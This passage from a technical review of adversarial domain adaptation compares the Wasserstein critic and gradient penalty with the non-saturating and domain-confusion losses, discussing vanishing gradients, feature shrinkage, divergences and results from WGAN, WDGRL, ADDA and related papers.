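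The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(p_S,p_T)=\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\pi}\,\|a-b\|.$$

Here $\pi$ is a transport plan, which pairs source features $a$ with target features $b$ and uses all the mass of both distributions. In the two-point example, the Wasserstein distance falls from 2 to 0.01 as the target feature moves from $-1$ to 0.99, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence does not change.

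### Parallel lines

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with two parallel lines. In feature alignment terms, the source features are spread evenly along the vertical line from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, and the target features along the line from $(\theta,0)$ to $(\theta,1)$. The encoder can change only the offset $\theta$. Any transport plan has to move all the mass at least $|\theta|$ sideways, and moving it straight across achieves this minimum, so the Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$.

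| Measure | Lines apart ($\theta\neq0$) | Lines together ($\theta=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | $\lvert\theta\rvert$ | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | $\log 2$ | 0 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | Infinity | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 1 | 0 |

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set. Like both divergences, it has the same value at every nonzero distance between the lines and drops to zero when they coincide. Only the Wasserstein distance has a useful gradient. Its derivative is 1 for positive $\theta$ and $-1$ for negative $\theta$, so gradient descent moves the target line towards the source line from any starting point.

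The example reflects a general result. If a generator's output varies continuously with its parameters, so does the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real distributions. Under a further mild condition, which ordinary feedforward networks satisfy, the distance is also differentiable almost everywhere. Neither statement holds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the real distribution is fixed, whereas a shared encoder moves both distributions. Continuity still holds because, by the triangle inequality, the distance between the two domains changes by at most the sum of the distances that the two distributions move. But the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will reduce the distance to zero, since the distance can still have local minima in the encoder's parameters.

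### How a critic measures the distance

Searching over all transport plans is intractable for large problems. WGAN instead uses a theorem called Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, which expresses the same distance as a search over score functions:

$$W(p_S,p_T)=\sup_{\|s\|_L\le1}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}[s(f(x))]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}[s(f(x))].$$

The condition $\|s\|_L\le1$ means that $s$ is 1-Lipschitz, so the scores of any two points $a$ and $b$ in feature space differ by at most $\|a-b\|$. For any transport plan, the difference between the two average scores equals the average of $s(a)-s(b)$ over the paired features, which is at most the average of $\|a-b\|$, the plan's cost. No permitted score can therefore give a difference above the minimum cost over all plans, which is the easy half of the theorem. The other half is that the best score attains this minimum. For the parallel lines with $\theta>0$,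 a score equal to minus the horizontal coordinate averages 0 on the source line and $-\theta$ on the target line, so the difference is $\theta$.

The critic, the network that learns the score $s$, has a loss of $-s$ on a source feature and $+s$ on a target feature. This is the linear loss from the previous section, which has no minimum, so training makes the critic steeper until the Lipschitz constraint stops it. With features at $+1$ and $-1$ and the score $s(z)=wz$, the difference in scores is $2w$, and the constraint holds $w$ at 1 however long training continues. With $\lambda=1$, each feature receives a gradient of size 1, compared with $4\times10^{-8}$ from the cross-entropy discriminator with $w=20$.

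Of the three factors in the encoder's gradient, the loss slope is now always 1 or $-1$. The score slope replaces the logit slope, and the constraint determines it. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani et al., 2017) proves that an optimal critic has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere under both distributions, provided that the critic is differentiable and the optimal transport plan moves all the mass. The encoder Jacobian can still be small, and the contributions of different examples can cancel. For instance, if a parameter shifts every source and target feature by the same amount, its total gradient is zero, as it should be, because the shift does not change the distance.

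Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that the gradient through a fixed optimal critic equals the gradient of the Wasserstein distance, wherever both exist. They conclude that engineers can and should train the critic to optimality, since more training makes the gradient more accurate without shrinking it. In a demonstration with two Gaussian distributions, the fully trained discriminator saturated, while the critic became nearly linear. The constraint also guards against excessive gradients. *Smoothness and Stability in GANs* (2020) shows that the optimal critic's gradient never exceeds 1, whereas losses based on the Jensen-Shannon or Kullback-Leibler divergence impose no such limit.

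The critic's loss can also help monitor training. In experiments on bedroom images, the loss fell as the generated images improved, while an ordinary GAN's estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence often stayed near its maximum of 0.69 even when the images were getting better. A reliable measure of progress would be especially useful in domain adaptation, which lacks target labels. But the critic's estimate contains an unknown scale factor that depends on its architecture, so estimates from different critics cannot be compared. *Some Theoretical Insights into Wasserstein GANs* (Biau, Sangnier and Tanielian, 2021) also points out that a network can represent only some of the 1-Lipschitz functions. Its objective therefore differs from the true distance, and experiments are needed to show how close trained critics come to it.

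### The direction of the gradient

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Continuity in Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2018) shows that even the Wasserstein distance can measure a difference correctly and still give the encoder no guidance. The proof above that no score can exceed the cost of a plan compares source features only with target features, so relaxing the constraint to $s(a)-s(b)\le\|a-b\|$ for $a$ in the source support and $b$ in the target support does not change the supremum.

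If the source and target features lie on two parallel lines one unit apart, a score of 1 on the source line and 0 on the target line is optimal under the relaxed constraint, and it gives the correct distance of 1. But the score is undetermined everywhere else. Moving from the target line towards the source, it could rise, stay flat or fall steeply, and in the last case the encoder would push the target features away from the source. This is the uninformative gradient described in the previous section, and it occurs here even though the critic measures the distance exactly.

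The full Lipschitz constraint, which applies to every pair of points in feature space, solves this problem. Suppose a source feature $a$ and a target feature $b$ satisfy $s(a)-s(b)=\|a-b\|$, the largest difference the constraint allows. For any point $c$ on the straight line between them, the score can rise by at most $\|c-b\|$ from $b$ to $c$ and by at most $\|a-c\|$ from $c$ to $a$. These two limits add up to $\|a-b\|$, so the score must reach both. It therefore rises with slope 1 from $b$ to $a$. No direction can have a steeper slope, so the gradient points toward the source feature. An optimal Wasserstein critic has such a line for each pair of features that the optimal transport plan matches.

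Zhou and colleagues prove that this property does not require the Wasserstein distance. If the critic's loss includes a penalty on its Lipschitz constant, each generated sample outside the real support is connected in the same way to some real sample, and this holds for a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. To test the result, they used ten CIFAR-10 photographs as the real data and ten noise images as the generated data. When they followed the gradient from a noise image, the path passed through one of the photographs, and different losses in the family gave almost identical results. In full-scale image generation on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy with the penalty achieved a Fréchet inception distance (a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better) of 16.36, compared with 19.64 for the linear loss.

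These results weaken the claim that the divergence itself must be replaced, because they indicate that the direction of the gradient comes from the constraint. The linear loss still affects the gradient's size. Suppose the slope of the score cannot exceed 1 and the features are at $+5$ and $-5$. A cross-entropy discriminator then passes each feature a gradient of 0.0067, while a linear critic passes a gradient of 1. At $+10$ and $-10$, the cross-entropy gradient falls to 0.000045 and the linear one is unchanged.

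A drawback of the linear loss is that adding a constant to the critic's score does not change the loss. In their 2019 paper, Zhou and colleagues prove that the optimal score is unique if the loss is strictly convex and the critic has a penalty on its Lipschitz constant. In their earlier experiments with the linear loss, the scores drifted up and down during training.

Ordinary GANs often work without any explicit constraint. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to common design choices, such as simple architectures and rectifier units, which tend to produce a score that rises smoothly from the generated samples to the real ones. When they gave the discriminator a more strongly nonlinear activation function, swish, ordinary GANs were very likely to fail, but GANs with a Lipschitz penalty still worked.

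### From weight clipping to the gradient penalty

The theory requires a 1-Lipschitz critic, but an ordinary neural network can be arbitrarily steep. WGAN limits the slope by weight clipping, which sets any critic weight outside $[-0.01, 0.01]$ to the nearer endpoint after each critic update. The algorithm updates the critic five times for each generator update.

Bounded weights make the critic $K$-Lipschitz for some constant $K$, and the dual then gives $K$ times the Wasserstein distance. $K$ depends on the architecture and the clipping threshold, and is usually unknown. This matters little in a GAN, because $K$ only scales the generator's gradient. In feature alignment, $K$ multiplies the alignment weight $\lambda$, so the same $\lambda$ can produce strong alignment with one critic and almost none with another.

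In an earlier version of *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), Arjovsky and colleagues called weight clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". With a large threshold, the weights can take a long time to reach their limits, which makes it harder to train the critic to optimality. Gradients can vanish if the threshold is small and the critic has many layers. They kept the method because it was simple and already worked well, and encouraged others to find a better one.

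The problem arises because backpropagation through the critic multiplies the gradient by one weight matrix for each layer. Gulrajani and colleagues observed that training pushes most of the weights to the two ends of the clipping range, so the size of each matrix is roughly proportional to the threshold. In a 12-layer critic with rectifier units and no biases, reducing the threshold by a factor of 10 while keeping the same pattern of signs would reduce the gradient by a factor of $10^{12}$. The score slope can therefore vanish or explode even though the loss slope is still 1 or $-1$.

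Gulrajani and colleagues trained a 12-layer critic on the Swiss Roll toy dataset with weight-clipping thresholds of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. At each threshold, the gradient either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. Clipped critics trained to optimality on several toy distributions also learned overly simple functions that missed much of the detail in the data, even though the generator was fixed.

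Their alternative is the gradient penalty, which acts on the slope of the score directly. The critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}[s(f(x))]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}[s(f(x))]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat z}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat z}s(\hat z)\|-1)^2\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, set to 10 in all their experiments. Each $\hat z$ is a random point on the straight line between a random source feature and a random target feature. The penalty pulls the slope towards 1 from both sides, because the optimal critic has a slope of 1 along the lines between features that the cheapest plan matches. Random pairs are not generally the matched pairs, so this is an approximation. Gulrajani and colleagues justify it by its good results in practice. They also remove batch normalisation from the critic, since it makes each score depend on the whole batch, while the penalty treats each input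 separately.

The penalty is a soft constraint, so the critic's slope can exceed 1. In the two-point example, with features a distance $\delta$ apart and a score with slope $g$ between them, the loss is $-g\delta+\gamma(g-1)^2$, which is smallest at $g=1+\delta/(2\gamma)$. With $\gamma=10$, the slope is 1.1 for features 2 units apart and 2 for features 20 units apart. The gradient therefore does not vanish, but the slope rises further above 1 as the distance grows, so the critic overestimates large distances.

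In their largest comparison, Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen GAN architectures on small ImageNet pictures with both the standard GAN objective and the gradient-penalised WGAN objective. They counted a run as successful if its inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, passed a threshold. With a threshold of 5, 147 architectures succeeded only with the penalised WGAN, 42 succeeded with both methods, 11 failed with both, and none succeeded only with the standard GAN. The penalised WGAN's main advantage is reliability. When both methods could train equivalent architectures, image quality was comparable, and on CIFAR-10 the penalised WGAN took longer to converge than a DCGAN.

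### Wasserstein distance between features

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, bring the critic and the gradient penalty to feature alignment. Their method is known as WDGRL. The paper's terms are easy to misread, because its "discriminator" is the task classifier. The network that compares the domains is the "domain critic". Each round of training proceeds as follows:

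1. Draw 32 labelled source examples and 32 unlabelled target examples, and compute their features.
2. Choose random points on the lines between source and target features.
3. Update the critic to increase the difference between its average source and target scores, minus the gradient penalty. The penalty applies at the features themselves as well as at the random points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the critic has taken five steps.
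5. Update the task classifier to reduce its loss on the source labels.
6. With the critic fixed, update the encoder to reduce the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the difference in scores. The gradient penalty plays no part in this step.

This procedure replaces gradient reversal with alternating updates. Shen and colleagues say they train the critic to optimality, but in practice they update it five times on the same 64 examples before updating the encoder. They chose five as a compromise between speed and accuracy, and acknowledge that WDGRL takes longer to train than DANN. Later applications, including *Domain adaptation in application to gravitational lens finding* (2024), follow the same scheme.

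Shen and colleagues argue that WDGRL should have better gradients than DANN whether or not the features fill their space. If the features lie on low-dimensional manifolds, the theorems on perfect discriminators apply. If the features fill the space, the optimal discriminator is still almost certain that a feature comes from the source when it lies in a region with hardly any target features, so that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient. With a Wasserstein critic, the slope of the loss with respect to the critic's output does not shrink for any example.

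The second part of this argument considers only the loss slope and individual examples, so it overstates the problem when the distributions overlap. For the two normal distributions in the previous section, the optimal discriminator's average gradient on target features is more than a quarter of the critic's, and a larger $\lambda$ could make up the difference. But if the centres move from $\pm1$ to $\pm2$, the discriminator's average gradient falls to about 0.0008, while the critic's stays at 1. The Wasserstein distance therefore has a large advantage only when the domains barely overlap.

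Shen and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with 2,000 examples in each domain to produce this situation. DANN's domain loss fell almost to zero and its classifier failed on the target data, while WDGRL classified that data well. Shen and colleagues describe the experiment as restrictive, and it shows only that the failure can occur.

Their other experiments use real data. The Amazon reviews dataset covers four domains (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances), and the task is to predict whether a review is positive. The Office-Caltech dataset contains images of ten kinds of object, also from four domains. Each dataset therefore gives 12 pairs of source and target domains. The table shows average accuracy on the target domain. It includes two methods that align features without a discriminator. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages of many functions of the features, and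 CORAL matches the features' covariances.

| Dataset | No adaptation | DANN | MMD | CORAL | WDGRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 77.84% | 80.74% | 81.22% | 82.16% | 82.43% |
| Office-Caltech, deep network features | 85.44% | 87.67% | 92.03% | 90.76% | 92.74% |
| Office-Caltech, hand-designed features | 43.4% | 46.57% | 45.95% | 46.10% | 47.25% |
| Email spam | 75.63% | 86.98% | 87.00% | 84.45% | 89.90% |
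| Newsgroup posts | 83.36% | 95.47% | 94.11% | 93.00% | 95.77% |

WDGRL has the highest average on every dataset, but its lead over DANN ranges from 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points. The lead is largest on Office-Caltech with deep network features, where WDGRL outperforms DANN by 11.7 points when adapting from Amazon product images to webcam images. MMD achieves most of the same average gain without a critic, so DANN may have performed unusually poorly on this dataset.

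The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the Wasserstein distance. WDGRL differs from DANN in its loss, its gradient penalty and the number of steps its critic takes, and any of these could account for the improvement. Shen and colleagues did not report the size of the encoder's gradient on the real datasets. They reported the best result from a search over settings for each method, with no measure of variation between runs, which makes the smallest differences hard to interpret.

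Results elsewhere are mixed. *Multi-layer Domain Adaptation for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Ciga, Chen and Martel, 2019) attached a Wasserstein critic to each layer of a network. When adapting from plain handwritten digits to digits blended with photographs, this method failed to converge, while DANN reached 90.8%. On chest X-rays from two hospitals, with the deepest network and the smaller dataset as the source, DANN failed to converge and the Wasserstein version reached 81.3%. But a version with an ordinary domain classifier and gradient reversal at each layer reached 80.9%, so aligning every layer seems to have mattered more here than the choice of distance.

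Even an exact Wasserstein gradient may move target features towards source features of the wrong class. It moves each target feature towards the source feature that minimises the total transport cost, regardless of class, so the features of a bicycle picture could move towards those of chairs. DANN's discriminator ignores classes too, so this weakness comes from aligning whole distributions, and changing the distance does not remove it. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (Andéol, Kawakami et al., 2021) explains why adding the label to the feature vector does little to help. Feature vectors are usually several orders of magnitude longer than label vectors, so differences in features dominate the transport cost. The paper uses a critic with a separate output for each class, weighted by the probability that the example belongs to that class.

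### Shrinking the features

The Wasserstein distance depends on the scale of the features. If an encoder multiplies every feature by 0.001, the distance falls by a factor of 1,000, but the domains are as easy to separate as before. The Jensen-Shannon divergence does not change, because an optimal discriminator can undo the scaling with larger weights. A Wasserstein encoder can therefore reduce its adversarial loss without aligning the domains. The gradient pushes the encoder toward this, because shrinking all the features by 1% always reduces the distance by 1%.

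The task loss offers only partial protection. Andéol and colleagues note that an invariant representation is very simple to obtain when it does not have to solve a task. For example, an encoder could map every input to the same vector. The task loss rules out this complete collapse because a classifier needs different features for different classes. It does not rule out uniform shrinkage, since the classifier can compensate by increasing its weights.

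A bound proved by Shen and colleagues shows why such shrinkage achieves nothing. Suppose that the classifiers under consideration are $K$-Lipschitz, which here limits how quickly a prediction can change with the features. Leaving aside sampling error, the target error $\epsilon_T$ and source error $\epsilon_S$ of any such classifier satisfy

$$\epsilon_T\le\epsilon_S+2K\,W(p_S,p_T)+\epsilon^*,$$

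where $\epsilon^*$ is the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. If the features shrink by a factor of 1,000, a classifier has to be 1,000 times steeper to make the same predictions. The distance falls and $K$ rises by the same factor, so their product does not change. Shen and colleagues argue that $K$ will not be too large in practice, because engineers usually regularise the weights of neural networks. Such regularisation also discourages shrinkage, since a classifier that cannot become steeper loses source accuracy when the features shrink.

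Another solution is to measure the distance relative to the spread of the features. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) uses a related Wasserstein distance to compare feature statistics across the layers of a network, and finds that features with large magnitudes dominate it. It therefore normalises the distance by the source statistics, which for a single feature means dividing the squared distance by the source variance. Shrinking the features of both domains equally then leaves the distance unchanged. *AdvFD* (2026) addresses the opposite problem in image generation, where an adversarial network can inflate a distance by expanding its features. It whitens the features, rescaling them so that the real data have a standard spread in every direction.

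A fixed source encoder also prevents uniform shrinkage. *MoCap-to-Visual Domain Adaptation for Efficient Human Mesh Estimation from 2D Keypoints* (2024) takes this approach, replacing the discriminator in Tzeng and colleagues' method with a WDGRL critic. The source encoder is pre-trained and only the target encoder changes, so shrinking the target features does not generally bring them closer to the source features. WDGRL uses a shared encoder and has no correction for scale, so an engineer cannot tell whether a falling critic estimate reflects alignment or shrinkage without also tracking the size of the features.

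### Close without overlapping

The other objection is that the Wasserstein distance can be tiny while the supports do not overlap. Parallel lines 0.01 apart have a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of $\log 2$. *Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) generalises this to distributions on low-dimensional manifolds. For any Wasserstein distance above zero, some distributions within that distance of the real one have supports that share no region of positive size with the real support. Under slightly stronger assumptions, a Jensen-Shannon divergence below $\log 2$ guarantees that the supports share such a region. The paper concludes that minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence forces the supports to overlap, while minimising the Wasserstein distance does not, even with a larger network.

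This is a real difference between the two objectives, but the guarantee applies only once the divergence has fallen below $\log 2$. When the supports are disjoint, the gradient of the divergence gives the encoder no direction in which to reduce it. The Wasserstein distance can bring the distributions close together, but training may then have difficulty converging because the gradient has the same size at every distance. With a learning rate of 0.1, parallel lines that are 0.05 apart jump to an offset of 0.05 on the other side, and then jump back. The same paper suggests that the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages squared transport distances, would behave better because its gradient shrinks with the remaining distance. But its dual is more complicated, and the paper offers no training method for it.

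How much the remaining gap matters depends on what the features are for. For classification, the bound above limits the damage. With $K=1$, a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 adds at most 0.02 to that bound on target error. A gap of that size is more serious if the features are supposed to hide where the data came from. Andéol and colleagues give the example of privacy rules that forbid anyone from recovering the source of a record. Two domains on separate lines violate such rules however close the lines are, because a sufficiently steep discriminator can still identify the domain of every feature.

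## The case for changing the encoder's loss

Three years before the Wasserstein GAN, Goodfellow and colleagues described the vanishing gradient and proposed a much smaller change. Early in training, a GAN's samples differ clearly from the real data, so the discriminator rejects them with high confidence and the generator's zero-sum loss goes flat. Goodfellow and colleagues change only the generator's loss and keep the discriminator and its cross-entropy loss. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) defends this remedy against the case for the Wasserstein distance, and Tzeng and colleagues adopt it for feature alignment. On this view, the zero-sum loss causes the vanishing gradient, so neither the discriminator nor its training has to change.

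### Swapping the labels

Under the zero-sum loss, the encoder minimises $\log(1-d(z))$ on a target feature. The non-saturating loss is $-\log d(z)$ instead, which is the cross-entropy the discriminator would have if the target feature carried the source label. The derivatives in the logit are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\log(1-d)=-d,\qquad\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\big(-\log d\big)=-(1-d).$$

Both losses push the logit of a target feature up, towards "source". If $d$ is the probability of "source" that the discriminator assigns to that feature, the gradient with respect to the logit has magnitude $d$ under the zero-sum loss and $1-d$ under the non-saturating loss, which swaps the labels. The two are equal at $d=0.5$, but at $d=0.01$ the non-saturating gradient is 99 times larger. It vanishes only as $d$ approaches 1, when the discriminator already classifies the target feature as source.

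In the two-point example, the gradient on the target feature changes from $w\,\sigma(-w)$ to $w\,\sigma(w)$. For weights of 1, 5, 10 and 20, the size of the new gradient is 0.73, 4.97, 10 and 20. It grows without limit because the loss slope stays close to 1 while training keeps raising the logit slope.

Fedus and colleagues explain that the non-saturating loss amplifies small differences in the discriminator's output $d$. The gradient of $d$ with respect to the feature $z$ is $d(1-d)\nabla_z s$, where $s$ is the logit. This gradient goes to zero with $d$, but the loss divides it by $d$ and leaves $(1-d)\nabla_z s$. This works only if the logit still has a slope. The perfect discriminator that Arjovsky and Bottou constructed outputs exactly 0 around every target feature, so the division gives zero over zero. A sigmoid network never outputs exactly 0, but its logit can be flat around the target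 features, and the non-saturating loss cannot restore a gradient there.

For any single target feature, the gradients of the zero-sum and non-saturating losses point in the same direction. Averaged over a batch, they can point in different directions, because the zero-sum loss gives most weight to target features that the discriminator already classifies as source, while the non-saturating loss gives most weight to those it classifies as target.

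### Parallel lines with a trained discriminator

Fedus and colleagues object that critics of the "standard GAN" often mean the zero-sum version, which few people train. Goodfellow and colleagues used the non-saturating loss for their published experiments, as did the best-known later implementations. The saturated discriminator in the WGAN paper's two-Gaussian demonstration is therefore a problem only for the zero-sum loss.

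The normal distributions used earlier, centred at $\pm2$ with a standard deviation of 0.5, show this. The optimal discriminator is $\sigma(16z)$. Its average gradient on target features is about 0.0008 under the zero-sum loss and about 16 under the non-saturating loss, compared with 1 for a Wasserstein critic. The non-saturating gradient therefore does not vanish even when the discriminator is optimal, as Fedus and colleagues claim. But normal distributions overlap everywhere, if only slightly, which keeps the optimal logit finite. Halving the standard deviation makes the non-saturating gradient four times larger, and it goes to infinity as the distributions shrink to points. When the supports are disjoint, there is no finite optimum, and the size of the gradient depends on when the discriminator stops training.

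Fedus and colleagues' main experiment turns the parallel-lines example into a training task. The data lie on a randomly placed line in a high-dimensional space. The generator maps one random number to a point on its own line, and has to learn the position and direction of the data line. The discriminator has a single hidden layer. Each run lasted 200,000 generator updates, with five discriminator updates for each one. They scored each setting by comparing the learned and true distributions and averaging the result over 1,000 runs.

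In a two-dimensional demonstration where the data and the generator's samples started on parallel lines, the non-saturating GAN moved its line onto the data. Gradient descent on the Jensen-Shannon divergence could not have done this because the divergence stays at $\log 2$ until the lines coincide. Fedus and colleagues point out that one success is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. They conclude that the divergence is useful for describing a GAN's equilibrium, but not for predicting the path training takes to reach it.

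In the same experiment, five discriminator updates per generator update did not make the gradient vanish, but 100 gave a worse fit than 1, 5 or 10. When the number of dimensions increased and the learning rate stayed the same, the non-saturating GAN fit the line less well than the other methods. It was also the most sensitive to its settings. Even with the changed loss, the user therefore still has to decide how much to train the discriminator, which was one of Arjovsky and Bottou's complaints about the zero-sum version.

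Gradient penalties reduced these weaknesses. Fedus and colleagues applied the penalty that Gulrajani and colleagues had designed for a Wasserstein critic to the non-saturating GAN's discriminator. In a separate version, they used the DRAGAN penalty, which applies near the real data and which other researchers had justified for the zero-sum game. Neither justification covers the non-saturating loss, yet both penalties improved convergence on the lines. The first penalty also made the GAN more robust to many discriminator updates, although extra updates did not always improve the fit.

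They then trained 27 settings of each model on coloured digits, faces from the CelebA dataset and CIFAR-10 photographs. Both penalties made the non-saturating GAN more robust and tended to improve its best results. With either penalty, it performed about as well as the penalised WGAN while using one discriminator update per generator update instead of five. The WGAN scored best on the digits and on CIFAR-10 according to an independently trained critic, but some of its settings on CelebA produced images that did not look like faces.

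These results suggest that much of the penalised WGAN's advantage comes from its penalty rather than the Wasserstein distance. They also weaken the case for changing only the encoder's loss, because the most reliable non-saturating GANs also had a modified discriminator.

### The divergence behind the new loss

Arjovsky and Bottou had considered the non-saturating loss before Fedus and colleagues wrote, and their objections to it have two parts. Theorem 2.5 identifies what the loss minimises when the discriminator is optimal. Since $s=\log\big(d/(1-d)\big)$, the loss splits into

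$$-\log d=-s-\log(1-d).$$

The optimal logit is $\log(p_S/p_T)$, so the average of $-s$ over target features is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)$. Freezing the discriminator does not change the gradient of this term, because the error it introduces is zero to first order. The remaining term is the zero-sum loss with its sign reversed, which contributes minus twice the gradient of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With the source distribution fixed, the result is

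$$\nabla_{\theta_f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[-\log d^*(f(x))\big]=\nabla_{\theta_f}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)-2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_S,p_T)\Big].$$

For the two normal distributions centred at $\pm2$, the first term supplies a gradient of 16 and the second subtracts 0.0008.

Arjovsky and Bottou find the minus sign troubling because it makes the second term push the distributions apart. They also note that this direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence severely penalises target features where source features are rare, but barely penalises failing to cover parts of the source distribution. In a GAN, this favours realistic images with little variety, a failure known as mode dropping.

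The minus sign turns out to be harmless. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, show that the two terms combine into a single divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)-2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_S,p_T)=2\,\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,p_S),$$

where $m$ is again the even mixture of source and target. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions match. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it has no upper limit, so it can keep a strong gradient when the distributions are far apart.

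To test the result, Shannon and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of two Gaussians. Zero-sum training settled near the minimum of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and non-saturating training settled near the minimum of the new divergence. The minima differ because a single Gaussian cannot match the mixture exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues claim, and Tzeng and colleagues repeat, that swapping the labels leaves the fixed points of training unchanged. This is true if the generator can match the data exactly, but the experiment shows that it is not true in general.

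Mode dropping is still a concern, and it matters for classification. Suppose the source features form two equal clusters, one for each class, and the target encoder puts every target feature in the first cluster. The new divergence is only 0.26. If instead the source features occupy one cluster and the target features occupy both, the new divergence is infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.22 in both cases. Swapped labels therefore penalise a target encoder heavily for producing features unlike any in the source domain, but only mildly for mapping both chairs and bicycles to the chair cluster.

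Shannon and colleagues also use their result to answer Fedus and colleagues. They argue that a large gradient between two separated Gaussians does not rule out that GANs minimise a divergence, because it is the gradient of a different divergence. This is a good answer for the Gaussians, but it does not explain the experiment with parallel lines. Theorem 2.5 and the later result both assume that the distributions have densities. When the lines are apart, the new divergence is infinite at every offset, so, like the constant $\log 2$, it provides no gradient. The generator in that experiment learned from an imperfect discriminator, whose logit evidently rose towards the data.

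### Large and noisy gradients

Theorem 2.6 covers the case Theorem 2.5 leaves out, where the supports are disjoint or low-dimensional and the discriminator is nearly perfect. By the chain rule, the gradient on a target feature is $-\nabla_z d/d$ times the encoder Jacobian. For a perfect discriminator, both $\nabla_z d$ and $d$ are zero, so in practice the gradient is a ratio of two errors. Arjovsky and Bottou model these errors as zero-mean Gaussian white noise, independent of each other and across points.

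The ratio of two such variables has a Cauchy distribution. Its tails are so heavy that it has no finite mean or variance. Averaging over a larger batch does not help, because an average of independent Cauchy variables is just as spread out as a single one. The distribution is also centred on zero, so limiting the size of the updates makes their expected value zero, and the encoder learns nothing.

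With the rippled discriminator described earlier, the non-saturating loss amplifies a gradient whose direction is unreliable. Near the target feature, the discriminator's output is about 0.001 and its slope is 1, so the zero-sum gradient is about 1. The non-saturating loss divides the slope by the output, which raises the gradient to about 1,000. At a distance of 0.003 further along, the gradient is just as large but points the other way.

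Arjovsky and Bottou concede that the independence assumption is too strong. It is false for a sigmoid network, because the slope of the probability contains $d$ as a factor, so the numerator shrinks with the denominator. In the two-point example at $w=20$, the output is 0.000000002 and its slope is 0.00000004, so their ratio remains 20. Gaussian errors would also make the discriminator's output negative at about half of the target features, which is impossible for a probability. The theorem describes what happens if the logit is rough on a very small scale, but it is not evidence that training produces such logits.

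Arjovsky and Bottou repeated their frozen-generator experiment with the non-saturating loss. The gradient norm grew sharply as the new discriminator trained, except when the DCGAN had already converged. The curves also became noisier, which they interpret as growing variance. They also report that updates with these gradients clearly lowered sample quality.

A gradient can grow without becoming noisy. In the two-point example, it grows from 0.73 to 20 but always points towards the source feature, and an optimiser such as Adam would cancel much of the increase. The loss of image quality is more serious, but overly long steps could cause it as easily as steps in random directions, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. The discriminator also trained far longer against a fixed generator than it would in normal use.

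Fedus and colleagues found no vanishing gradient with five discriminator updates and a poor fit with 100. Arjovsky and Bottou found harmful gradients when the discriminator trained for a long time. These findings conflict less than they appear to, since both are consistent with a loss that works well until the discriminator gets too far ahead.

### Oscillation and domain confusion

Tzeng and colleagues apply the non-saturating loss to feature alignment in their method, ADDA. They reject gradient reversal because they argue that the discriminator converges quickly early in training and its gradient vanishes, but they give no measurements to support this. The target encoder minimises $-\log d$ on target features, and Theorem 2.5 applies directly because the source encoder is frozen.

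In DANN, both distributions move, and the natural extension is to swap the labels of both domains:

$$L_{\text{swap}}=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[\log d(f(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\big[\log(1-d(f(x)))\big].$$

Each half then follows the gradient of its own divergence with the other domain held fixed, and the two halves do not generally add up to the gradient of either divergence.

Tzeng and colleagues expect this arrangement to oscillate, and the two-point example shows how. Suppose the two features are free parameters with a learning rate of 0.1, and $w=20$. Each feature receives a gradient of 20 and moves by 2, so the features swap places exactly. The encoder's loss is now almost zero, but the domains are as easy to separate as before. The discriminator only has to change $w$ to $-20$, and the features swap back.

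The zero-sum loss also encourages the source and target features to change places, because it falls as the target feature moves into the source region. Its gradient is largest after the exchange, when the discriminator is confidently wrong. The swapped loss is more likely to cause the first jump because its gradient is large while the discriminator is confidently right.

An encoder loss that avoids this incentive comes from Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*. Their domain confusion loss is the cross-entropy between the discriminator's output and a uniform target, which for two domains gives each example the loss

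$$-\tfrac12\log d(z)-\tfrac12\log(1-d(z)).$$

The proposed encoder loss has derivative $d-\tfrac12$ in the logit for both source and target features. The slope is zero at $d=\tfrac12$, and its size approaches one half as $d$ approaches 0 or 1, whether or not the discriminator classifies the feature correctly. With $w=20$ and a learning rate of 0.1, each feature moves by 1, and the two meet at zero. Moving further would not lower the loss, but a steeper discriminator can still cause an overshoot. At $w=40$, each feature moves by 2, and the two change places.

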